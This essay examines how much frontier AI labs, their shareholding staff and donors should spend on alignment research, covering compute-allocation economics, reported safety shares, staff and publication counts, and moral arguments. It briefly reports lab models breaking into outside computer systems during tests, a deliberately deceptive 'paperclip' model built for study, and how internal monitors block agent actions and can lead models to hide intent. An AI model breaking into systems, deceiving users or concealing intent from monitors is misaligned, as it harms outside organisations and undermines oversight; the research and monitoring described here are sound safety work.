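# How much AI developers, their staff and wealthy donors should spend on alignment research

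## What is alignment research, and who is being asked to pay for it?

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Much of it happens inside the frontier labs, the few companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Some of these companies say the technology could do enormous harm. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company that believes this and keeps building AI has to decide how much of its money, staff and computing power to devote to preventing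 the harm. Employees who own shares in the company have to decide how much of their own money to give, as do wealthy donors with no tie to it.

Events in 2026 made the decision urgent. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents by date. OpenAI then held back a new model, and at the end of November Anthropic postponed training its next one by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

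### What the researchers do

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment that gives a fair idea of alignment research. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, set out to build a version of the company's Claude model that deceived its users on purpose. Users would know about one of its goals, to give helpful and harmless answers, but not the other, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger's team would then apply reinforcement learning with human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns from a second model that predicts human ratings, and check whether the deception survived. If it did, developers could not rely on the usual method to remove deception that arose by accident. If it vanished, that would be good news, but Hubinger pointed out that the team might just not have tried hard enough to make the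 model deceptive.

Safety research includes alignment research as well as evaluation (finding out what a model can do), monitoring, the prevention of misuse, and security. Google's test of its Gemini model's hacking skills is an example of evaluation. The test could show Google what an attacker might do with the model, but it does not by itself change how the model behaves. It was also one of the incidents of 2026, because in May the model got into three real companies, in one case by guessing passwords.

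Capability research is work meant to make AI systems more capable. The clearest example is pretraining, the long first stage in which a new model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January.

These kinds of work overlap. Training on human ratings makes a model better behaved and also more useful, which helps it sell. According to Mathur, part of Anthropic's safety effort in late 2026 consists of improving pretraining data and the practice environments for reinforcement learning, which are also used to make models more capable. Writers also define alignment differently. The Associated Press, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, defines it as making AI systems behave in parallel with human values and intent. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, uses "alignment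 research" for almost anything that increases society's control over powerful AI, including defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Under the narrower definition, jailbreak defence is safety research but not alignment research. One lab could therefore report a much larger alignment budget than another while doing the same work.

### Three uses for the same chips

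All of this runs on compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a single lab, divides the lab's compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers, which means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. The same chips can do all three jobs. Gan quotes Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares in the United States, in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded supply. So an hour of chip time spent on the paperclip experiment can't be used to train the next model or earn revenue.

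For his calculations, Gan assumes a lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. He did not measure that split, and Anthropic's own accounts suggest a different one. Serving paying customers made up less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

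A lab that wants more compute for safety can take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers makes their service slower or scarcer but doesn't change when each new level of capability arrives. Taking it from capability research delays every later model. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each dangerous level arrives, but in Gan's model it also adds danger. Some danger builds up every month that people run a model of a given capability, because each month brings new chances for misuse or misbehaviour, and a slower lab spends more months at each level. The rest of the danger comes with each gain in capability, however fast the lab makes it, so delay alone doesn't reduce it. Customers also lose something from delay, because they wait longer for better models.

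Skilled people are scarce, much as chips are. The first technical employees Anthropic moved to alignment, security and monitoring came mainly from the teams that train and run its models.

### The payers and what they control

The companies have powers that nobody else can buy. They divide the compute, assign the staff, choose release dates and decide who may study a model before the public sees it. Often very few people hold these powers. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of the seven can decide an ordinary issue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic also has a Long Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders meant to hold the company to its mission, but the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz's reading in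 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The company also issued about 847 million shares to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary. At the November 30 closing price of $106.45, those shares were worth about $90 billion.

Staff who hold shares control their own wealth and labour. After Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, nearly all of its 5,300 employees were millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. An ordinary engineer there has no say over how the company divides its compute, but can give away the proceeds of a share sale, ask to work on safety, or leave. Founders direct the company's resources and also own private wealth, so how much the company should spend and how much they should give personally are separate questions. Each of Anthropic's founders planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the flotation, and Mint reports that they have made non-binding pledges to give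 away 80 percent of their shares eventually.

Wealthy donors, and the foundations that spend for them, control money that does not depend on any lab's commercial plans. They can pay for university groups, nonprofits and critics whom no lab would employ. They cannot assign a lab's compute, and they see an unreleased model only if the lab lets them. Donors also have the whole of human misery to choose from. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that when he joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019 it was setting up a team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes, with a special focus on how much could be at stake in powerful AI. (As the title says, he then went to work for a lab. The people in this field move between the groups quite freely.)

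Governments could pay too. Fox argues for a drastic increase in public funding for alignment research, on the grounds that it is cheap, faces little partisan opposition and does not require voters to be worried. Public funding would come from taxpayers in general, but labs, their staff and donors are being asked to pay because they build the systems, profit from them or have the means to help.

### Why a market may buy too little of it

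An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a lab sells access to a risky model, the lab and its customers share the gains, but the possible harm extends to everyone. Shareholders can lose no more on their investment than their shares are worth. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's value at around $1.3 trillion, about 1 percent of the $118 trillion that the world economy produced in 2025. So investors who thought only about protecting their investment would be protecting a small fraction of what a catastrophe could destroy. They also have a real motive apart from the share price, because they would lose everything along with the rest of us.

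A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer cannot easily keep from people who have not paid. A published method for detecting deception in a model is close to a pure public good. The lab that develops the method pays the whole cost, and its rivals get it free. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counts other companies' ability to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes among the strengths of Anthropic, which he runs. He is right that this is good for the world, but it also gives a lab that seeks only profit less reason to do the work.

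Labs have a commercial reason to fund some alignment research, because customers will pay for a model that does what they ask. The shortfall should be worst in work on dangers that customers never notice or that only future models will pose. Competition may widen it. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, although he also holds that a lab known for responsible conduct attracts better staff, which pushes its rivals to copy it.

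Economists use expected value to judge whether research to prevent an uncertain disaster is worth its cost. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 billion research programme lowered the chance of an event that would kill eight billion people by one in a million. In expectation, the programme would save 8,000 lives at $125,000 each. The reduction in probability is hard to estimate because no experiment shows how much a given budget changes the chance of something that has never happened. Gan works backwards to get such a figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the probability of losing control of AI at 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed and 40 percent under a stricter regime. Gan treats the stricter regime as a 12-month pause and asks how productive safety research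 would have to be for the pause to make that much difference.

Marginal return is what the next unit of spending buys, as distinct from the average of everything spent so far. Gan writes the pace of safety learning, relative to its pace when safety gets 5 percent of compute, as

y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

where s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety research. Half of the learning happens with no dedicated compute at all, for example because the lab studies models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute. Going from 5 to 10 percent adds about 21 percent to the original pace. The next five points add about 16 percent, and the five after that about 13. The square root is an assumption, and the true curve could be steeper or flatter, but most estimates of what to spend need some curve of this general shape. A lab that looks only to its own profit will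 stop at the point where another dollar no longer pays for itself. Because much of the benefit goes to outsiders, that point comes too early for everyone else.

### Total, share and margin

When people argue about whether a lab or a donor should spend more, they are often answering different questions.

One question is how much everyone together should spend on this research in a given year. Answering it means weighing the cost against the reduction in risk, and even a correct answer could leave open who should pay.

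Another is about the share that each payer owes, which depends on things like who created the danger, who profits from it and who can afford to help. This differs from a lab's safety share, which is the fraction of its own research compute, staff or budget that goes to safety research. A 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which Gan cites, would have at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Because the proposal sets a fraction of the budget, the minimum sum would double if labs doubled their budgets, whether or not the danger had doubled.

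The question about the margin is whether a particular payer should spend one more dollar now. The answer depends heavily on the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much money it can spend in a given period before extra money achieves little. If every competent researcher already has a job and enough compute, another million dollars may mostly raise salaries.

A payer's fair share can differ from the amount that would do the most good if spent now. Suppose the right total is $10 billion and ten payers owe $1 billion each, but only one pays. That payer has done its share, yet the field is still underfunded, so its next dollar would do more good than if the others had paid. This leaves open the question of whether fairness lets it stop there. Now suppose a lab has fallen far short of its share in a year when the field has no one left to hire. It still owes the money, but setting it aside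 or using it to train new researchers might do more good than spending it all by the end of the year.

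## How much do frontier labs spend on safety now, and what counts?

Anyone who thinks the labs should spend more on safety needs to know what they spend already. The figures in circulation run from about 3 percent to 20 percent, mostly because they count different kinds of work and divide by different totals. The table sorts six things that a lab might enter in a safety budget. The narrow definition covers only alignment research, and the wide one covers all safety research. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.)

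| Activity | Narrow definition | Wide definition | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interpretability study, which examines a model's internal workings | Yes | Yes | It helps developers learn what a model is pursuing, which its behaviour may not reveal |
| Training a model to follow instructions | Doubtful | Doubtful | It fits the definition of alignment, but customers pay for it and a lab would do it anyway |
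| Running monitors on deployed agents | No | Yes | Monitors catch bad actions without changing the model behind them |
| Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | No | Yes | Security keeps thieves from running the model without its safeguards |
| Child-safety filters | No | Yes | They prevent misuse and harm to users, whatever the model's goals |
| AI agents doing alignment research | Yes | Yes | The research is the same whether a person or a program does it |

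Instruction-following is the hardest of these to classify, because a lab with no interest in safety would do the same training to please its customers. An estimate of how much a lab gives up for safety should exclude this work, but an estimate of all the effort that goes into making models controllable should probably include it, because it reduces risk whatever the motive.

Monitoring raises a different problem, because designing a better monitor is research but running one on every agent is an operating cost. That cost grows with the number of agents, so a lab that deploys more of them will report more safety spending even if it learns nothing new about alignment. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked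 every action before it happened. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human. Most of this is routine operation rather than research.

Child-safety filters protect children who use these products today, and labs should have them, but they do very little to reduce the chance that a much more capable model escapes human control. If labs are asked to pay because of the catastrophic risk they describe to investors, a large safety budget spent mostly on these filters could leave that risk almost unchanged.

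### Safety work that makes models more capable

Capability spillover is the gain in capability that results from safety work. An interpretability team that finds out why a model loses track of long documents has done much of the work needed to fix the problem, and the fixed model is a better product. Spillover makes safety spending harder to measure, since a lab can classify the same project as either safety or capabilities work. It also means that some safety spending brings more powerful models sooner, which offsets part of the extra time the spending was meant to provide.

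In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to score models. Using dozens of models and safety benchmarks, they measured how closely the scores on each benchmark tracked the models' general capability and the compute used to train them. When the correlation is high, the models that do well on the safety benchmark are the ones that do well on everything, so a lab can climb the safety ranking just by training a bigger model. Many of the benchmarks had high correlations. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean passing off that kind of improvement as progress on safety.

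For example, an honesty benchmark might consist of factual questions that people often get wrong. A larger model has learned more facts and gets more of the questions right, so its honesty score goes up even though nobody has worked on honesty.

The test is more useful for flagging suspect benchmarks than for confirming good ones. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have no correlation with capability. A high correlation isn't conclusive either, because the labs with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case even a sound safety benchmark would track capability.

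The correlations between safety scores and capability are out of date, because they describe chat models from 2024 and earlier, whereas the failures of 2026 involved agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Breaking in takes skill, so more capable models could easily score worse on a test for that kind of behaviour. Checking claims of safety progress against general growth in capability still seems right, but the method doesn't apply neatly to budgets, because labs commit money and chips before there are any scores to correlate.

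Measuring safety budgets requires a way to classify labs' activities. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose one in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit the compute that labs use to improve capabilities, and they expect companies to relabel work to stay under the limit. They would therefore rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. They don't worry much about activities that use little compute, since misclassifying them makes almost no difference. They acknowledge that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything a lab does as a capability activity. They prefer a more complicated rule because it lets companies use the remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information.

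Under that approach, training a model to follow instructions would probably count as capability work. It makes sense to be similarly strict when checking whether a lab has met an obligation to fund safety, because the lab benefits from counting generously. However, under a strict count, labs will sometimes get no credit for work that did reduce risk.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what the company counted as safety work. Because the figure includes evaluation, it covers more than alignment research.

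Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, but news reports disagree about what it means. Infobae, The Indian Express and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* report that 12 percent of the compute for research led by AI agents went to safety projects. That would be about twice the share for the company's research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research compute, which would not measure safety's share. More outlets support the first reading, but they may all be paraphrasing one ambiguous sentence. Mint writes that for AI-driven research "the share was about 12%", which could mean either. Because of this ambiguity, the 6 percent figure is safer to use.

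Even that number covers only one week, and the safety share can change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, with 6 for safety and 40 for pretraining a new model. If it postpones the pretraining and uses those 40 units to serve customers, the safety share of research compute rises to 10 percent, though safety research still gets only 6 units. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if the labs agree to slow down together.

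Business Today reports that the company calls its estimates conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. A lab can make a serious effort on safety with a small share of its compute, since many safety experiments need far less compute than training a frontier model.

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic used roughly $18,000 of compute to have nine Claude agents work on an open-ended safety research problem. The agents worked on their own, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97 percent of the performance gap on the task in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. This was one project whose result the researchers could score, and many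 alignment problems lack a clear score. Still, if agents can do more of the research, compute will start to replace salaries, and the share of a lab's compute that goes to safety will become a better guide to its safety effort than it is now.

Another limitation is that Anthropic reported this number about itself. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor measurements like this one.

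### What Anthropic's accounts add

Converting a percentage into dollars requires a total, which Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus provides. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* also reports. According to Tom's Hardware, serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, at most 27 percent of the total. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost up to about $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and use inside the company.

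None of these lines shows safety spending separately. According to The Indian Express, a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September also had no figure for spending on safety research, though it gave roughly 80 pages to risk factors and 48 to describing the business. In the draft, Anthropic described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

As a rough estimate, if the July share had held throughout the half-year and the whole $5.93 billion had been research compute, safety would have taken about $356 million. That would be 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute and about 2 percent of its $16.3 billion in revenue. It would also pay for nearly 20,000 projects the size of the nine-agent experiment, so most safety compute presumably goes to work that needs much more compute. Both assumptions are shaky, because the $5.93 billion includes staff using Claude for ordinary tasks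 and the sample week fell just after the half-year ended.

The estimate also leaves out staff salaries. Compute made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, or 58 percent, so salaries could account for much of its safety spending. Four percent of all compute is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumed for the lab in his model.

Tom's Hardware estimates that the pool for training, research and internal use was $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, so it grew almost fivefold in a year. If safety had kept a constant 6 percent of the pool, spending on safety compute would have grown at the same rate. Anthropic could truthfully call that a huge increase, even though safety's share had not risen.

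### OpenAI's two figures

Mark Chen of OpenAI reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. That figure is an increase, so safety's total share depends on what it had before. If it had 2 percent, it would now have 7 to 12 percent, and if it had 10 percent, it would now have 15 to 20 percent. Without knowing the starting share, nobody can tell whether OpenAI now gives safety a larger share of its compute than Anthropic does.

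In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of risky work and said the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). Inference means running a model rather than training it. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent of its compute that OpenAI promised to safety research in 2023.

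The system applies to training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also applies whenever anyone runs Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released in August. One part of the system reads the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. Classifiers, small programs trained to recognise warning signs, monitor the model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't clear the flag in that time, the run stops.

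OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute falls under the system, and the cost of monitoring depends on that share. Monitoring would add 2 percent to the company's compute if a tenth of that compute were monitored inference, and 10 percent if half were. This spending goes to detection, so it counts only under the wide definition. OpenAI's earlier research found that this kind of monitoring doesn't remove all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent.

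The company says it will absorb the cost rather than charge customers, which makes this a clearer sacrifice than instruction-following training. In the same month, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks while it hardened its research systems and tested them with attacks. Losing that time may be a major sacrifice for a lab, but neither a pause like that nor Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model would appear in any safety share.

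### Counting people

The labs refused to say how many safety staff they have, so a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to estimate the number for a 2026 piece carried by Mint. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

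Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, counting people who work on aligning models with human values, on security, and on keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report software flaws for a reward, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. These choices raise the count, but relying on public profiles lowers it, because many people don't describe their work in enough detail for a search to find it.

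OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work, "not siloed into one function", and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people at the company missed many whose day job is reducing risks. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive one. None of the three would give its own figure. xAI did not respond.

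Anthropic's objection has some force. An engineer who spends half the week fixing training exercises that reward a model for cheating is doing safety work on any sensible definition, and no LinkedIn search will reveal it. But the labs know their own staff and could settle the matter whenever they like. Even if Glass.ai had missed two out of every three safety workers, the true share would be only about 10 percent. (The count also dates quickly. The more than 100 people whom Anthropic moved to safety in November come close to matching the 119 that Glass.ai had found there.)

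Measuring researchers' time would handle shared roles better than job titles do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research, including how researchers divide their time. The paper argues that existing data, mostly scores on capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Automation will also make headcounts less informative, because a lab could keep the same number of safety staff while adding thousands of AI agents to its capability teams.

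Headcount is a poor guide to output. The columnist notes, as a sign of thin investment, that one person was the main author of the 84-page set of moral guidelines Anthropic wrote for Claude. But the columnist also notes that a core team of about a dozen, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that won Google DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. A small safety team with plenty of compute might achieve more than a large one without it.

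### Counting publications

Publications are the one part of a lab's research that anyone can look up. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examined 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. It used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from the title alone, how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. It then sorted the items into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share had changed over time.

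The share of Anthropic's posts that were about safety fell steadily. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly, though much of DeepMind's output was about applications and experimental capabilities. The author, who thinks the safety share should be very high, concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

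The data support that conclusion only weakly. A title is limited evidence of what a piece is about, and the count gives a year's work by a large team the same weight as a short note. The companies also publish differently. Google DeepMind's items come from an index of papers, while the other two choose what to put on their blogs, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic. The author recognises these problems and suggests an innocent explanation for Anthropic's decline, which is that the people who work on products such as Claude Code may just have become more vocal. The same decline could have appeared even if Anthropic had doubled its safety research over those years.

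Secrecy probably also distorts the count. A lab gives away more of an advantage by publishing a better training method than by publishing a safety technique, so publications may overstate the safety share. An older estimate from Georgetown University put safety at about 2 percent of all AI research, but that figure covers the whole field, so it can't serve as a benchmark for any one lab.

### Making the figures comparable

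None of the compute figures covers Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Google DeepMind appears in the staff and publication counts, xAI appears only in the staff count, and Meta appears in neither.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. The reports could, for example, separate AI research and development, safety research, and running models for customers. Lifland wants them mainly as a first step towards slowing AI development, and says he has medium confidence in his arguments. The reports would also provide a comparable, independently checked figure for the share of compute each lab uses for safety research.

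Auditors would still need to agree on the categories. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an invented lab that uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers, 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for research that doesn't advance capabilities, and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. Another 7 percent is idle. If only the non-capability research counts as safety, the lab's safety share is 4 percent of all its compute, or about 6 percent of its research compute, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. If the safeguard classifiers also count, the share of all compute is 8 percent. An auditor could honestly certify any of the three figures, so a rule requiring labs to spend a minimum share on safety would have to specify which measure to use.

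## Why would developers and donors owe this money at all?

An auditor could certify that a lab gives 6 percent of its research compute to safety, but that would not show whether the lab owes more. Critics who want it to spend more need a reason why it must. Four arguments might provide one. They differ on who has to pay and where the obligation ends, so a payer can fully satisfy one and still fall short on another.

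### 1. Beneficence

People who can prevent something terrible without giving up much ought to do so. An AI catastrophe would be terrible, and funding alignment research makes one less likely. So people with money to spare ought to fund the research.

Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) gave this kind of argument its best-known form. At the time, nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the whole world had given about £65 million. The strong form of Singer's principle is that people who can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance" ought to do so. The moderate form covers only very bad things and doesn't require people to sacrifice anything morally significant. On either version, someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning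 must wade in, because muddy clothes are morally insignificant when a child is dying. Singer argues that this duty doesn't depend on how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. He concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that calling it "charity" falsely implies that keeping the money isn't wrong.

The principle applies to anyone with money to spare, including donors who have never owned shares in an AI company. Under the strong form, which Singer believes is correct, donors must keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. Under the moderate form, they can stop earlier, but how much earlier depends on what counts as morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur raised this problem, and Singer later agreed that the moderate form makes the duty too easy to avoid. For instance, a lab's managers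 might call a three-month lead over a rival morally significant, which would excuse them from giving it up under the moderate form. Under the strong form, they would have to show that the lead matters about as much as the harm they could prevent by giving it up.

Beneficence gives rich people a large obligation to do good, but it obliges them to fund alignment research only if that is among the best uses of their money. Singer holds that people have no duty to give aid that is unlikely to work, and that they should choose the most effective type. A donor who reasonably believes that malaria nets save more lives per dollar than alignment research does should therefore buy nets.

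### 2. Risk creation

People who expose others to danger without their consent must reduce the danger or stop exposing them to it. Frontier labs, by their own account, expose everyone to some chance of catastrophe, and hardly anyone has agreed to this. So the labs must reduce that chance.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to have other people put one's health or property at risk. The right can't be absolute, or nobody could drive in a town where someone else lives, so Hansson looks for a rule about when people may override it. Risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total harms, but that would let a factory endanger its neighbours whenever customers elsewhere gained enough. Allowing only risks that directly benefit the person exposed would stop almost all technology.

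Hansson proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger each other and all get the same freedom to drive. Hansson includes the word "equitable" to rule out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is left barely better off, while a protected class takes most of the gains.

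Frontier AI doesn't clearly pass this test. Some of the people at risk use the models, and many more might eventually get better medicine because of them. But the labs never asked the people at risk for their consent, and some of them will get very little in return for bearing the risk. A lab could make the risk easier to justify by sharing the gains more widely or by giving the public some say over what it builds. Safety spending does neither, but it lowers the risk that the lab has to justify.

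Environmental policy has a related idea, the polluter-pays principle, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1972. The principle originally made polluters bear the cost of preventing and controlling pollution, whereas negligence law mostly deals with harm after it happens. A lab that applied the same idea would treat the cost of making its own models safe as an ordinary cost of production, as a factory does with the cost of its filters.

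This argument applies mainly to the labs and the few people in each who decide what to train and release. An engineer who works on a dangerous model bears some responsibility for it, but a donor with no tie to AI bears none. The amount owed depends on the danger, so a small company with a very dangerous model could owe more than a rich one whose models can do little harm. Being unable to afford the precautions doesn't excuse the small company, because it can avoid the cost by not building the model.

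### 3. Benefit

People who grow rich from an activity that endangers others owe those others part of the gain. Shareholders and staff are growing rich from frontier AI, so they owe part of what they make. Writers on climate justice call a similar idea the beneficiary-pays principle.

Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose neighbours bear the whole health risk but get only a small share of the economic benefits. It seems unfair for the owners to keep all the profit while the neighbours bear the risk, even if the owners have followed every regulation and nobody falls ill.

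The benefit argument applies to some people who don't create the risk, such as early investors with no role in the lab's work, employees who left years ago with valuable stock, and arguably chip suppliers. It also gives donors who made their fortunes in AI a reason to give that other rich people lack. People who use free chatbots benefit too, but hardly enough to owe anything.

The argument doesn't determine what fraction of the gain people should hand over. Even 1 percent of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion value would be $13 billion, or about $1.60 for each of the world's eight billion people. Spending that money on research that lowers the danger would probably help people more than dividing it among them, which is the best reason to pay this debt through alignment research. The debt also can't exceed the gain, so if the company's shares became worthless, its investors would owe nothing under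 this argument, even if its models were as dangerous as before.

### 4. Commitment

People who promise to do something owe it to those who relied on the promise. Some labs have promised safety work, and staff, donors and officials have made decisions based on those promises, so those labs owe them the work.

OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to doing the research required to make highly capable AI safe. In 2023, OpenAI also promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The second promise would be easier to audit, but 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had in 2023 is a much smaller fraction of what it has now.

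A company's legal form can be a commitment too. The Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) describes a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Anthropic is one, and so is the company through which OpenAI does business. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, which commits it to taking safety seriously but not to spending any particular amount on it.

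A commitment applies only to whoever made it and requires only what they promised. The pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their shares are explicitly non-binding. A company can fairly withdraw a promise with enough notice, but not after researchers have turned down other jobs because of it. If commitments were the only reason to owe money, a lab that had promised nothing would owe nothing, and labs would have a reason not to make promises.

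### Demandingness and fair shares

Following Singer's strong principle would leave many comfortable people working full time to relieve suffering and not much better off than the refugees they were helping. Critics take this as evidence that the principle is wrong, because they think morality has to leave people room for their own lives.

Singer replies that people's reluctance to accept a conclusion doesn't show that the argument for it is unsound. Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson raised a more practical worry, that people will ignore a moral code if it asks too much of them. Singer answers that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. In any case, he says, the worry concerns only what to require of others, not what each person ought to do. He does accept a limit where giving more now would reduce the total given. A country that gave away 40 percent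 of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it ended up giving less than if it had given 25 percent. Similarly, a lab that spent all its revenue on safety this year might have no revenue to spend next year.

The demandingness objection is much weaker for these payers than for ordinary people. A founder who sells $250 million of stock and gives away $200 million keeps $50 million. Even on the moderate principle, it is hard to see what morally significant thing the founder has lost. The objection has more force for a junior researcher who has a family and whose shares might lose most of their value.

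Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, thinks the real problem with such principles is that they make unfair demands on people who comply when others don't. He argues that people should have to give only what their fair share would be if everyone gave. On this view, a developer or donor that has given its share can stop, even if alignment research is short of money because others refuse to give.

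Singer had considered a similar argument, that he need give only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He answers that not everyone will, and people will go hungry if he acts as though they had. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), from the blog Philosophy, et cetera, adds that people in need shouldn't suffer for others' moral failings either, and that they have far more to lose than the donor.

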